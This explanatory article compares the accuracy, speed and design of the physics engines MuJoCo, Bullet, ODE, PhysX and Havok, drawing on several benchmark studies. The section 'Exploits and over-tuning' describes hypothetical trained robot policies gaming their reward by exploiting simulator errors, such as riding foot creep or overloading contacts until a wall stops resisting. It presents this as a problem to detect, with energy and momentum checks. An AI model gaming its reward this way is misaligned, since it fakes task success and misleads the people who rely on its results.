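# How accurate and how exploitable are the physics engines MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok?

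## What a physics engine computes and how the five engines differ

A physics engine is software that computes how bodies move and touch, one small time step after another. Game studios use physics engines to simulate toppling crates and limp characters falling down stairs. Animators use them for crowds and debris, and roboticists use them to test machines before building them or risking damage to them. Over the past decade, people have also used them to train robots by trial and error. A learning algorithm runs a simulated robot through millions of attempts at walking or grasping and rewards the attempts that go well. This produces a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. The policy learns only from the engine's approximation of physics, so its success can come to depend on the engine's errors.

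Five engines recur in research on those errors: MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine), PhysX and Havok. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov built the same models in all five and compared how they ran. They also develop MuJoCo, as they state in the paper, so there is reason to read their rankings with some care. Their description of how each engine worked at the time is less open to dispute.

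### One time step

An engine stores a position and a velocity for everything that can move, and it runs a fixed routine to advance the simulation by one time step, usually written h. NVIDIA's robotics software takes 60 steps per second by default. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* recommends smaller time steps for complicated mechanisms and notes that people often simulate humanoid robots at 100 steps per second or more.

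The routine begins with collision detection. A quick test discards pairs of bodies that are far apart. An exact geometric calculation on the remaining pairs then gives the points of contact, the direction in which the surfaces face each other, and the depth of any overlap. Next, the engine adds up the known forces, such as gravity and motor torques, and calculates the velocity each body would have if nothing blocked its motion. For a one-kilogram ball at rest on a floor, with a time step h of 1/60 of a second, gravity alone would produce a downward speed of 9.81/60, or about 0.16 metres per second.

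The floor blocks the ball, so the constraint solver searches for contact and joint forces that make the velocities permissible. For the ball, it finds an upward impulse (force multiplied by time) of 0.16 newton-seconds, which exactly cancels the fall. The engine then moves every body with its corrected velocity and repeats the process.

Contact forces are easy to compute for a single ball, but a hand closed around a tool has dozens of contacts. The force at each contact depends on the forces at all the others, and friction ties the sideways force at each point to the pressure there. Erez and colleagues note that the standard formulation requires solving an NP-hard problem at every step, and no known method solves such problems quickly in all cases. Each engine therefore makes compromises, which differ from engine to engine.

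### Two ways to describe a robot

In Cartesian coordinates, every body has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and the solver has to enforce each joint as a constraint. In joint coordinates, the engine stores the joint angles and computes the position of each link from them.

An arm with six links and six hinges, bolted to a table, has six degrees of freedom. The Cartesian description needs 36 coordinates, six per link, and five constraint equations per hinge, 30 in all. The joint description needs the six hinge angles and no joint constraints. In general, a robot with N links has 6N coordinates in the Cartesian description and about N in the joint description.

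More than speed is at stake. When a solver stops short of the exact answer, a Cartesian arm comes slightly apart at the elbow. An arm in joint coordinates cannot, because no combination of angles describes a dislocated elbow. The price is a more tangled equation of motion:

M(q) q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) = τ + Jᵀλ

Here q lists the joint angles, M is the inertia that resists joint acceleration, g is gravity, τ is the motor torques, and Jᵀλ is the effect of the contact forces λ on the joints. The term c collects the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, which depend on velocity. When the upper arm swings quickly, for example, these forces pull on the forearm even if its own motor is off.

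Joint coordinates suit tree-shaped mechanisms. A loop, such as the one formed by two hands locked together, needs an extra joint that the solver enforces as an ordinary constraint, so joint error returns at that joint. Joint coordinates don't reduce the number of variables for a heap of loose objects, since 27 free capsules have 162 degrees of freedom with or without them.

### Hard contact, soft contact and the solver

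Hard contact forbids overlap. Write λ for the force with which two surfaces push on each other and v for the speed at which they separate. The rule at each touching point is

λ ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, λ·v = 0.

Two bodies in contact can separate but cannot sink into each other. The contact force between them can only push, and it is zero when they are separating. These conditions, applied to all contacts and combined with a simplified friction law, form a linear complementarity problem (LCP).

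Soft contact lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart as the overlap grows. MuJoCo uses soft contact and finds the forces by convex optimisation, a class of problem in which every downhill path leads to the same lowest value. This makes the computation fast and reliable, but the contacts yield a little. Jemin Hwangbo and Dongho Kang of RSL, a robotics laboratory at ETH Zurich, who wrote a competing engine, RaiSim, saw this in their benchmark from around 2018. The feet of ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, slid steadily across the floor in MuJoCo until the researchers changed a setting that suppresses slip.

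The distinction between hard and soft engines has since become less clear. Since version 5.1, PhysX has offered what the *Rigid Body Dynamics* chapter of NVIDIA's PhysX manual calls compliant contacts. If a user sets a material's bounciness to a negative number, PhysX uses a spring and damper at each contact instead.

Most game engines solve their contact problem iteratively, commonly with a method called projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). The solver corrects the constraints one at a time. Each correction slightly disturbs neighbouring constraints, so the solver repeats the process for a set number of iterations and leaves whatever error remains. By default, PhysX runs four iterations that correct positions and one that corrects velocities, according to the *Simulation* chapter of NVIDIA's manual. PhysX also has a newer solver, temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS), which divides the time step into one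 slice per position iteration and moves the bodies after each slice. NVIDIA recommends it for mechanisms that join heavy parts to light ones.

A policy can detect the effects of these shortcuts. PhysX, for example, moves bodies with velocities that include a correction for overlaps and open joints, then removes the correction before reporting the velocity. NVIDIA warns that the reported velocity will not in general match the distance a body has moved. A policy trained on the reported velocity may therefore receive a different signal on a robot that estimates speed from successive encoder readings.

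By default, TGS applies gravity for the whole step at the start but applies a joint's spring force slice by slice. This can cause errors when a spring holds up a weight that should hang still. With two slices, the spring has cancelled only half of gravity's pull when the engine first moves the weight, so the weight sinks a little. The solver cannot restore both the weight's position and its zero velocity in the remaining slice, so the engine reports motion in a joint that should be still. An optional setting that spreads gravity over the slices removes the problem.

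### Integrators

The rule for getting from one instant to the next is the integrator. All five engines in the 2015 comparison relied on some form of Euler integration when bodies touch. The usual form is semi-implicit Euler:

v(new) = v + h·a, then x(new) = x + h·v(new)

where a is the acceleration. The order matters a good deal. Explicit Euler moves the body with the *old* velocity, and for a frictionless spring that small change creates energy. Each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. At 60 steps per second and ω = 10, the energy grows about fivefold in one second, from nothing. Semi-implicit Euler on the same spring gives an energy that wobbles but does not run away.

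Semi-implicit Euler is a first-order method, so halving the time step halves the accumulated error. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) combines four samples of the forces per step, and for smooth motion halving its step cuts the error about sixteenfold. But an impact changes velocity in a jump, and RK4's fourth-order accuracy is derived for motion without such jumps. MuJoCo's developers got RK4 to run alongside contact by treating the change in velocity over a step as if it were an acceleration, but in their tests RK4's advantage disappeared once bodies touched.

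### Settings that keep a simulation from blowing up

Three settings turn up throughout work on simulated robots, and all of them trade some physical accuracy for stability.

The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the share of a position error that the solver tries to remove in one step. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets a constraint yield in proportion to the force on it. Suppose a joint has come apart by a distance e, which is growing at speed v, and λ is the force along the gap. The solver then aims for

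v = −(ERP/h)·e − CFM·λ.

With CFM at 0, the joint closes the whole gap in one step if ERP is 1, and a fifth of it if ERP is 0.2. The formula is equivalent to a damped spring with stiffness ERP/(h·CFM) and damping (1 − ERP)/CFM, where h is the time step. Halving the time step without changing ERP or CFM therefore doubles the stiffness of every such joint and contact.

Hwangbo and Kang set both ERP and CFM to zero for most of their benchmark. A non-zero ERP greatly reduced overlap, but it did so by adding an artificial force, which stops the simulation from conserving energy and momentum. PhysX has a setting similar to CFM. NVIDIA's *PhysxSchemaPhysxRigidBodyAPI Class Reference*, which covers PhysX settings in the Omniverse platform, lists a scale factor that weakens the response of constraints on jointed robots, with a default of 0.025.

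Armature is extra rotational inertia at a joint. It represents the inertia of the motor's rotor, which is small but has a much larger effect at the joint because the rotor spins many times for each turn of the joint. Armature also makes the simulation more stable, because a joint with more inertia vibrates more slowly. Semi-implicit Euler is stable for an undamped spring only while the timestep h is below 2/ω, where ω is the spring's angular frequency. A joint with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² has an ω of 100 radians per second, so the limit is 20 milliseconds. Adding 0.03 kg·m² of armature lowers ω to 50 and doubles the limit to 40 milliseconds. Users may be tempted to choose the value that stops the shaking instead of the one that matches the motor, and this choice later affects whether a policy still works in another engine.

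### The five engines

| Engine | Made for | Coordinates in 2015 | Contact and solver in 2015 | Integrator in 2015 | Main changes by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Robotics and control | Joint | Soft, convex optimisation | Semi-implicit Euler or RK4 | Open source; GPU versions |
| Bullet | Games and graphics, later robotics | Cartesian; joint mode unfinished | Hard, iterative | Euler | Working joint mode; PyBullet |
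| ODE | Games and general simulation | Cartesian only | Hard, iterative or exact | Euler, with special care for rotation | Maintenance releases |
| PhysX | Games | Cartesian | Hard, iterative | Euler, without Coriolis forces | True joint coordinates; gyroscopic option; TGS; open source |
| Havok | Games | Cartesian; joint option untested | Hard, iterative | Euler, without Coriolis forces | Still closed; free browser build |

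MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, grew out of control research in Todorov's group at the University of Washington. A program that finds good motor commands by simulating many candidates needs a fast engine whose contact forces vary smoothly. MuJoCo's basic design has hardly changed since 2015. The project's home page, *Advanced physics simulation*, lists joint coordinates, soft contacts, three solvers and a choice of Euler or Runge-Kutta integration. MuJoCo was commercial software until Google DeepMind bought it in 2021, made it free and published the source code in 2022. Two later versions for graphics processors, MJX (2023) and MuJoCo Warp (2025), can run thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. Newton, a newer robotics engine backed by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, uses MuJoCo Warp as a core solver.

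Erwin Coumans wrote Bullet, an open-source engine that spread from games into robotics. Its original design uses Cartesian coordinates and an iterative solver called sequential impulse, which amounts to PGS. Bullet had a joint-coordinate mode in 2015, but Erez and colleagues could get it to work reliably only on systems without contact. This multibody mode was a standard feature by version 2.88, which Hwangbo and Kang tested. By then Coumans and Yunfei Bai had also added PyBullet, a Python interface that loads standard robot description files. PyBullet made Bullet a common free choice for learning experiments while MuJoCo cost money. Bullet's robotics interface includes gyroscopic forces by default. Version 3.25 came out in 2022.

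ODE is the plainest of the five. It uses Cartesian coordinates and offers both an iterative and an exact contact solver, although Erez and colleagues could not get stable runs out of the exact one. It handles rotation well because it treats the gyroscopic term with a semi-implicit method, which most of its rivals lacked in 2015. ODE was the default engine of Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, so the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams controlled a simulated Atlas humanoid, ran on ODE. Erez and colleagues report that this simulation was borderline usable for at least six of the programme's nine months, despite a well-funded team of experts. ODE has had a 0.16 series of maintenance releases since June 2017, so Hwangbo and Kang were too harsh when they cited a release from that month to describe it as no longer actively maintained. Current versions of Gazebo default to another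 engine, DART.

PhysX has changed the most. In 2015 it was NVIDIA's games engine, and its "articulations", the option for jointed figures, did not use true joint coordinates. PhysX 4 replaced them with articulations that do, according to the slides of NVIDIA's *PhysX 4 Raising the Fidelity and Performance of Physics Simulation in Games*. The slides also present the TGS solver, though the current manual dates it to version 5.1. NVIDIA's *Articulations* describes the new articulations as having "zero joint error by design", and the computation they need grows with the number of joint degrees of freedom instead of the number of links. Version 4.1 moved them onto the graphics processor, according to the release notes reposted in JeGX's *NVIDIA PhysX SDK 4.1 released* (2019). This made PhysX well suited to training many robots at once, and both of NVIDIA's robot-learning packages, Isaac Gym and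 Isaac Lab, use it.

NVIDIA opened the PhysX source code in stages. The main code has been open source since December 2018, according to an NVIDIA announcement quoted in 80 Level's *NVIDIA's PhysX & Flow Are Now Fully Open-Source*. NVIDIA released PhysX 5 publicly in November 2022, but kept the code for graphics processors closed until version 5.6, which *NVIDIA open-sources PhysX's GPU simulation code* (Thacker, 2025) covered in April 2025. Outsiders have since been able to read the part of the engine used for most large-scale training.

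Havok is the hardest of the five engines to study. It is a commercial games engine, owned by Microsoft since 2015 and licensed to studios. Erez and colleagues found no way to query the angle of a hinge through its interface, and none of the workarounds they tried, including advice from Havok's engineers, worked well enough. Without a working PD controller (one that acts like a spring and damper pulling a joint towards a target angle), they left Havok out of their grasping test. Since 2023 a compiled build has come free with Babylon.js, a toolkit for 3D graphics in web browsers. This helps web developers more than roboticists, who rarely train policies in Havok.

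### Does PhysX still leave out Coriolis forces?

Erez and colleagues called PhysX and Havok unsuitable for robotics where accuracy matters, mainly because both ignored Coriolis forces. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that joins MuJoCo to the Unreal game engine, repeated the claim that PhysX omits these forces, although the software had changed since the original criticism. Checking the claim requires treating free bodies and jointed ones separately, because "Coriolis" refers to a different mathematical term for each.

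For a free body the term in question is the gyroscopic one, ω × (Iω), in Euler's equation of rotation:

I ω̇ + ω × (Iω) = τ

Here I is the body's inertia, ω its angular velocity and τ the torque on it. The term is zero for a spinning ball but not for a book thrown in the air, and it makes the book tumble when someone spins it about its middle axis. An engine without the term would let the book turn at a constant rate about a fixed line forever, which violates conservation of angular momentum. With no torque on the book, the direction of its angular momentum should stay fixed, but in this simulation it swings round the line as the book turns, unless the line coincides exactly with one of the book's axes of symmetry. Reducing the time step does not fix this, because the term is missing from the model and the simulation therefore converges on the wrong motion.

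Current PhysX makes the gyroscopic term optional. In the manual, NVIDIA advises users to leave it out when they want speed and stability, and to switch it on for flywheels and tumbling bodies. The default depends on how users access the engine. A copy of a PhysX header file in the repository of the game engine Flax sets gyroscopic forces to false by default in the low-level function that prepares bodies for the solver. In Omniverse, the same option is on by default. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg* leaves it unset. In Orbit, the package's predecessor, an unset value left the existing setting unchanged, so most robot training presumably uses Omniverse's default.

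PhysX articulations, which can model jointed robots, include Coriolis and centrifugal forces. The manual documents their use in the simulation and describes a function that computes them separately. Articulations included these forces before PhysX offered the option for free rigid bodies. In *Physics simulator options* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a member of the team told lowellm that articulations did integrate Coriolis forces and that free rigid bodies might get them later. The team member added that free bodies seldom need them in robotics, except when catching spinning objects or working in zero gravity.

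The 2025 statement is therefore wrong about jointed robots, and it holds for free bodies only when the option is off. A narrower criticism still holds, because PhysX integrates these forces explicitly, from the velocities at the start of the step, and with TGS it computes them once per step rather than once per slice. At high rotation speeds, this can add energy to the motion. NVIDIA advises users who simulate humanoid figures that they may need damping or speed limits to keep them stable, but these remedies also depart from real physics. The Havok finding is more than a decade old and would need a new test before being applied to current releases.

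### Exploits and over-tuning

A policy can depend on its engine in two ways that look alike to an observer. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward by relying on an engine error, such as force or energy with no physical source. An over-tuned policy obeys physical laws but is fitted to one engine's values for properties that also vary in the real world, such as how springy the ground is or how quickly a motor responds, and it fails when those values change.

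ANYmal's sliding feet show how similar over-tuning and exploitation can be. A policy that timed its steps to suit the slow creep of the simulated feet would be over-tuned. A policy that stood still and let the creep carry it towards the goal, collecting reward for distance, would be exploiting the engine, because real feet would not creep on level ground. PhysX leaves room for a cruder exploit. When a scene needs more contact memory than the user has allowed, the engine starts to drop contacts and joint constraints, and it issues warnings only in builds with extra checks. A robot would be exploiting this if it earned reward by crowding a corner with contacts until a wall stopped resisting.

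To tell an exploiting policy from an over-tuned one, an experimenter has to check whether the energy a robot gains matches the work its motors did, whether its momentum changes without an outside force, and whether solid parts pass through each other. If the suspected error comes from integration, shrinking the time step should also shrink the benefit of an exploit. This test is imperfect because a smaller step can also stiffen the contacts and disrupt a policy that was merely over-tuned. Cross-engine transfer, in which a policy runs without retraining in a different engine, is weaker evidence still. Over-tuned policies fail it as readily as exploiting ones, and an exploit can pass it if both engines share the same fault.

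## The 2015 comparison of all five engines

Shrinking the time step can also measure how accurately an engine solves its own equations, and Erez and colleagues used this method for most of their 2015 comparison. They developed MuJoCo, had used it in their own research for about five years, and knew it far better than the other four engines.

Few roboticists at the time had much basis for choosing an engine. Ivaldi, Padois and Nori (2014), in *Tools for dynamics simulation of robots*, surveyed 119 people, most of them university researchers. ODE was the main tool of 11%, Bullet of 5%, MuJoCo of 2% and PhysX of 1%. 71% had never heard of MuJoCo. Respondents rated stability as the most important feature of a simulation, ahead of speed and precision. Ivaldi and colleagues also wrote that practical comparisons were very hard to find, partly because much of the software was closed and newcomers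 didn't know the best settings for each program.

### The same robot in five engines

Erez and colleagues wrote a small common interface for all five engines. It could start a simulation in a given state, advance it by one time step under given joint torques, and read out the position and velocity of every body. They described each robot once, in MuJoCo's file format, then used MuJoCo to read the file and rebuilt the same bodies and joints in the other engines.

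To keep the models identical across engines, the comparison used only hinge joints, spheres, capsules and a flat floor, with ordinary friction and no bounce. It left out boxes and detailed meshes, which are common in models of real robots and make collision detection harder.

Some engines still needed special treatment. Havok had no flat plane, so a very large box served as the floor. PhysX's articulations had no simple hinge, so the PhysX robots consisted of separate bodies with constrained joints. ODE ran 50 solver iterations per step, because in an earlier test it had needed about that many to match Bullet's accuracy. With fewer iterations, ODE would have run faster but computed contact forces less accurately.

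Erez and colleagues considered proposing a benchmark that each developer could run independently, which would have removed the conflict of interest. But they expected the other developers to ignore it, so they published results instead.

### The consistency error

Most robot motions have no known exact solution to compare a simulation with. No formula gives the path of a falling humanoid, and conservation of energy and momentum can't be used as a check, because friction and motors change the robot's energy and the ground changes its momentum. Erez and colleagues therefore compared each engine with itself.

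They first ran the engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond, or 64,000 steps per simulated second, and treated the result as the reference. Then they restarted the engine from a state on the reference path, ran it for a short interval with a larger time step, and measured how far the bodies ended up from where the reference run had put them. They repeated this for 10 short pieces of the path and averaged the results:

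e(h) = (1/10) · Σ ‖x_h(k) − x_ref(k)‖, for k = 1 to 10

Here x_h(k) is the position of the bodies at the end of piece k when the time step is h, and x_ref(k) is their position at the same moment in the reference run. This average is the consistency error, in metres. They calculated it for time steps that doubled from 1/64 of a millisecond to 32 milliseconds.

When a ball falls for a time T, semi-implicit Euler with a time step h puts it too low by ghT/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After a tenth of a second, the error is 7.8 millimetres with a 16-millisecond step and less than a hundredth of a millimetre with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. The reference run is therefore close enough to the exact answer to be used in its place.

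The pieces have to be short because contact amplifies small differences. Two capsules that meet almost head-on may slide past each other on either side, depending on a difference much smaller than the width of a hair. Both outcomes are physically possible, so the distance between the two outcomes a second later is a poor measure of error.

Any engine can reduce its consistency error by taking smaller time steps, but this slows the simulation. Erez and colleagues therefore plotted the error against the simulation's pace, the number of simulated seconds computed per real second. An engine that completes 5,000 steps per second runs at 5 times real time with a 1-millisecond step and at 50 times with a 10-millisecond step.

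### Four systems and their raw speeds

The first of the four test systems was an arm with 35 joints, modelled on the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with human-like fingers. It closed its fingers around a capsule. The second was a humanoid with 25 joints that fell to the floor and wriggled as its motors applied wave-like torques. The third was a chain of five links on frictionless hinges, moving in a plane without touching anything. The fourth was 27 loose capsules falling onto the floor, much like the demonstrations game developers use to show off an engine.

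All tests ran on one desktop processor, an Intel i7-3930K, and the timings include only each engine's stepping function. The table gives thousands of time steps per second, with MuJoCo using Euler integration.

| System | MuJoCo | ODE | Havok | Bullet | PhysX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping arm | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Humanoid | 14.5 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Planar chain | 243.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 6.4 |
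| 27 capsules | 3.6 | 23.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

MuJoCo was fastest on the three jointed systems. It was almost seven times as fast as ODE on the chain, but only 8% faster on the grasping arm, the system most like a real robotics problem.

Joint coordinates probably explain much of MuJoCo's lead on the chain. Bullet's unfinished joint-coordinate mode worked on this system and ran at 81,400 steps per second. That was more than three times as fast as ordinary Bullet, but a third as fast as MuJoCo. Contact narrows the gap because the engine then spends more of its time on contact forces, which joint coordinates do little to simplify.

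MuJoCo was the slowest engine on the capsule test, where ODE ran more than six times as fast. MuJoCo was slow because its solver worked with a matrix A = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ, where M is the inertia of the system and J converts the motion of the bodies into motion at the contacts. Each entry of A describes how a push at one contact changes the speed at another. In a heap of loose objects, M and J are mostly zeros, but the matrix the solver ends up handling tends to fill with non-zero entries, and the computation grows at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of objects.

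Erez and colleagues also tried an experimental solver that avoided building A. With 250 capsules it was 76 times as fast as the old solver, and its computing time grew only in proportion to the number of capsules. In preliminary tests it was still about half as fast as the game engines.

### Which engines were most consistent

MuJoCo had the best trade-off between speed and consistency error on all four systems by orders of magnitude, even on the capsules, where its steps were the slowest. Its advantage was largest on the planar chain, which Erez and colleagues attribute mainly to the RK4 integrator. On the three systems with contact, RK4 was no better than Euler.

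PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. Both were heavily optimised for games, where keeping a stack of crates standing matters more than simulating its fall accurately. The curves for ODE and Bullet are incomplete for the grasping arm because both engines became unstable at larger time steps, before there was a meaningful error to measure.

### Keeping hold of an object

Erez and colleagues also used the grasping arm for a practical test. A PD controller pulled each finger joint towards a clenched fist with a stiffness of 0.4 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 0.005 newton-metre-seconds per radian. Once the hand had closed on the capsule, gravity and the arm's controllers swung the arm around. The researchers recorded the largest time step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end. They left out Havok because they had no working controller for it.

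Erez and colleagues deliberately used a simple controller, because a robust one can hide the differences between engines. They cite *LocoTest*, Giovanni and Yin's 2011 study of walking controllers, in which the choice of engine made little difference. They list Havok among the engines in that study, but Giovanni and Yin used PhysX, ODE, Bullet and a commercial engine called Vortex.

Multiplying the largest successful time step by the raw speed gives the fastest pace at which each engine could simulate the grasp:

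| Engine | Largest time step that kept the grasp | Steps per second | Usable pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (Euler) | 16 ms | 6,500 | 104 × real time |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 3,000 | 6 × real time |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | 6,000 | 1.5 × real time |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | 2,900 | 0.09 × real time |
| Havok | Not tested | 3,700 | Unknown |

Bullet takes about 11 seconds to compute one second of grasping. ODE computed each step almost as fast as MuJoCo, so nearly all of MuJoCo's speed advantage over ODE came from its larger time step. MuJoCo with RK4 also maintained the grasp at a time step of 16 milliseconds, but RK4 calculates the forces four times per step, which would slow it to roughly 26 times real time.

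These figures are rough because each time step tested was double the one before, so an engine listed at 2 milliseconds might also have kept the grasp at 3.9. The gaps between the engines are much larger than this uncertainty. All four engines tested kept the grasp when their steps were small enough, so their models of physics allow a hand to hold a capsule, and the failures came from how they calculated the motion at larger steps.

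### Energy and momentum

Some of the systems can also be checked against conservation laws. Without gravity or a floor, the humanoid's total momentum must stay constant however it moves its limbs. Erez and colleagues called this version the astronaut. For the energy test, they also switched off its motors, joint limits and self-collisions and set its limbs moving, so its kinetic energy should stay constant too. The planar chain needs no modification to conserve energy and angular momentum, but it does not conserve linear momentum because the hinge at its fixed end transmits force to the world.

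RK4 performed best in the energy tests, by orders of magnitude. The motions in these tests are smooth, with no impacts, so RK4 benefits fully from its higher order of accuracy. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's manual, describes the same advantage in more recent versions of the engine. For systems that conserve energy, RK4 remains clearly better than the simpler methods even when they take four steps for every RK4 step, so that both use the same amount of computation. One complicated pendulum supplied with MuJoCo soon diverges under Euler but conserves its energy well under RK4.

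ODE conserved the astronaut's angular momentum very well despite using Euler integration. Erez and colleagues attribute this to its semi-implicit treatment of the gyroscopic term. MuJoCo's recommended integrator now treats that term implicitly for loose bodies, which slightly damps their tumbling.

PhysX and Havok omitted the gyroscopic term at the time. The astronaut test can expose this omission, but the planar chain test cannot, because each link turns about an axis of symmetry perpendicular to its length, and the term is zero for such a rotation.

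In the linear momentum test, the engines that used Cartesian coordinates beat MuJoCo, even when MuJoCo used RK4. In Cartesian coordinates, total momentum is the sum P = Σ mᵢvᵢ. A joint applies an impulse p to one body and −p to its neighbour, so the two cancel in the sum. They cancel even if the solver stops early and gets p wrong, which means an arm can separate at the elbow without changing the robot's total momentum. The only remaining source of drift is rounding error. Larger time steps mean fewer steps and therefore fewer roundings, which is probably why the Cartesian engines became more accurate in this test as the time step grew.

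Momentum is harder to preserve in joint coordinates because the formula for it depends on the robot's pose. Take a floating base of mass m₁ carrying a light rod of length l with a mass m₂ at its tip. If the base moves sideways at speed u and the rod turns at a rate ω at angle θ, the sideways momentum is

P = (m₁ + m₂)·u + m₂·l·cos θ·ω.

A semi-implicit Euler step first changes u and ω, using forces calculated for the old angle, and then moves the rod to a new angle. The change in cos θ should exactly offset the changes in u and ω, but over a finite step it does so only approximately. Each step leaves an error proportional to h², and there are 1/h steps per second, so the drift per second is proportional to h. RK4 follows the curve of the formula more closely and drifts less, but the changes still don't cancel exactly.

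### What a consistency test cannot detect

The consistency error's weakness is that its reference comes from the engine under test. If a programmer entered 5 metres per second squared for gravity instead of 9.81, the falling ball's consistency error at 16 milliseconds would drop from 7.8 to 4 millimetres. The engine would look almost twice as accurate, even though falling objects would accelerate at about half the correct rate.

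An engine may also get a better consistency score by omitting forces. Leaving out the gyroscopic term, for example, makes a free body's rotation easier to calculate. Erez and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only errors of integration, not errors in the model. PhysX and Havok came last even though the measure can favour engines that omit forces, so their poor scores cannot simply be caused by the omission.

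An engine can also look less consistent than it is when the effect of a setting depends on the time step. ERP and CFM control how constraints correct errors and yield. If both stay fixed, a joint or contact becomes 2,048 times as stiff when the step shrinks from 32 milliseconds to 1/64 of a millisecond. Part of the measured error then comes from simulating a much stiffer joint or contact in the reference run than in the coarse run. Users can compensate by adjusting both settings along with the time step. MuJoCo largely avoids the problem because its developers defined its contact forces in continuous time, with settings in physical units.

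*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) gives a less favourable picture of MuJoCo's contact model. It reimplemented several engines' contact methods in one program, so that differences in coordinates and default settings could not affect the results. In the consistency test, a steadily growing force dragged a cube across a plane. The convex contact model, the type that MuJoCo uses, was more sensitive to the time step than the alternatives.

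The reason is a simplification that makes the problem convex. A sliding object rides slightly above the surface, at a height of

gap = h·μ·v,

where μ is the coefficient of friction and v the sliding speed. For a cube sliding at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the gap is 0.4 millimetres with a 1-millisecond step and 6.4 millimetres with a 16-millisecond step. MuJoCo's developers argue in the manual that this counts as an error only if contact is perfectly hard. Real materials give way a little, and an object pressed into a soft surface does rise slightly when it starts to slide. That argument is reasonable for a rubber foot, but a real foot's rise does not depend on a programmer's choice of time step.

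Another experiment in the same paper placed a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. Solvers that correct one contact at a time, as most game engines do, failed to converge within 10,000 iterations, but the Newton method used by MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics engine, worked well. A hand on the end of an arm has a milder version of the same imbalance, because its light fingertips are attached to heavy links. MuJoCo's good consistency in 2015 therefore probably came from its joint coordinates and solver rather than its law of contact.

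A direct way to look for errors in the model is to check whether different engines agree. *RFW-W* (2026), a paper about generating objects and scenes for robot simulation, makes this check with newer software. The researchers dropped 2,257 objects from three heights in five orientations, using PyBullet, MuJoCo, a newer simulator called Genesis, and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX. They labelled each object by how often its movement, rotation and overlap with the floor stayed within set limits.

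All four simulators gave the same label to 80.77% of the objects. For the rest, roughly one object in five, the choice of simulator could change the result of a simple drop. MuJoCo agreed with Isaac Sim on 90.87% of objects and with PyBullet on 87.55%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.481, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even full agreement would not prove the simulators right, since they could all make the same mistake.

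### How joint damping affected the grasp test

The grasp test depended on damping in the finger controllers as well as on contact, and Erez and colleagues did not apply that damping in the same way in every engine.

Consider one finger joint with inertia I, turning at speed v and slowed by a damper of strength b. With explicit damping, the engine calculates the damping force from the speed at the start of the step:

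v(new) = v − h·(b/I)·v = (1 − hb/I)·v

The speed shrinks as long as hb/I is below 2. Above 2, each step reverses the motion and makes it faster, so the damper adds energy instead of removing it.

The damping in the test was b = 0.005. If the inertia is I = 0.000001 kg·m², about that of a 5-gram fingertip 2.5 centimetres long, the joint is unstable unless the time step h is below 2I/b, or 0.4 milliseconds. At 1 millisecond, the speed is multiplied by −4 in every step and grows about a million times in ten steps, even if the finger touches nothing.

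Implicit damping uses the speed at the end of the step:

v(new) = v − h·(b/I)·v(new), so v(new) = v/(1 + hb/I)

The denominator is always greater than 1, so the damper slows the joint at any time step. With a 16-millisecond step, the same fingertip keeps 1/81 of its speed after one step. MuJoCo does this for a whole robot by adding h times the damping to the inertia before it calculates the new velocities.

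In the 2015 test, the controllers used implicit damping in MuJoCo but explicit damping in Bullet. Bullet had a built-in damper that Erez and colleagues thought would probably be more stable, but they did not use it because its settings were not in the usual units and they wanted the controllers to match. For ODE, they wrote their own controller, which used the measured angle and speed of each joint. They did not use an implicit version that the Gazebo team had developed but not yet added to the official code.

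The 2015 comparison used PhysX's built-in joint drive. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, a contributor explained that the drive calculates its force from the joint's projected state at the end of the step, which makes it implicit. The thread concerned a later version, but the drive may well have worked the same way in 2015. If so, the two engines with implicit damping came first and second, followed by the two with explicit damping.

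Peters and Hsu (2014) had already pointed out this difference in *Comparison of Rigid Body Dynamic Simulators for Robotic Simulation in Gazebo*. They listed Bullet's joint damping as explicit, and ODE's as implicit only in their own modified copy of ODE. When they tested bodies on springs, the explicit springs became unstable at large time steps.

The illustrative fingertip would have worked with a step of 1/4 of a millisecond and failed at 1/2, which matches ODE's limit. That match depends on a guessed inertia, so it suggests that damping was a cause but doesn't prove it. Bullet's result needs a further explanation, because Bullet required a step eight times smaller than ODE's with the same joints and damping.

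MuJoCo's limit may have come from the controller too. Its integrator treated damping implicitly but the controller's spring explicitly. For a joint with very little inertia, this is stable only while the timestep h is below about 2b/K, where b is the damping and K is the spring's stiffness. With b = 0.005 and K = 0.4, the limit is 25 milliseconds. MuJoCo kept the grasp at 16 milliseconds but not at 32, which matches this single-joint calculation. An integrator that MuJoCo's developers added in September 2026 also treats the spring implicitly, which removes this limit.

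Erez and colleagues called it an open question whether better tuning could improve the game engines' results, but they doubted that ODE could use a timestep far above 1 millisecond even with implicit damping, given the trouble with grasping in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge. At 1 millisecond, ODE would run the grasp at 6 times real time, level with PhysX and still about 17 times slower than MuJoCo. MuJoCo would probably still come first in a fairer test, but the claim that it simulates a grasp more than a thousand times faster than Bullet is much less certain.

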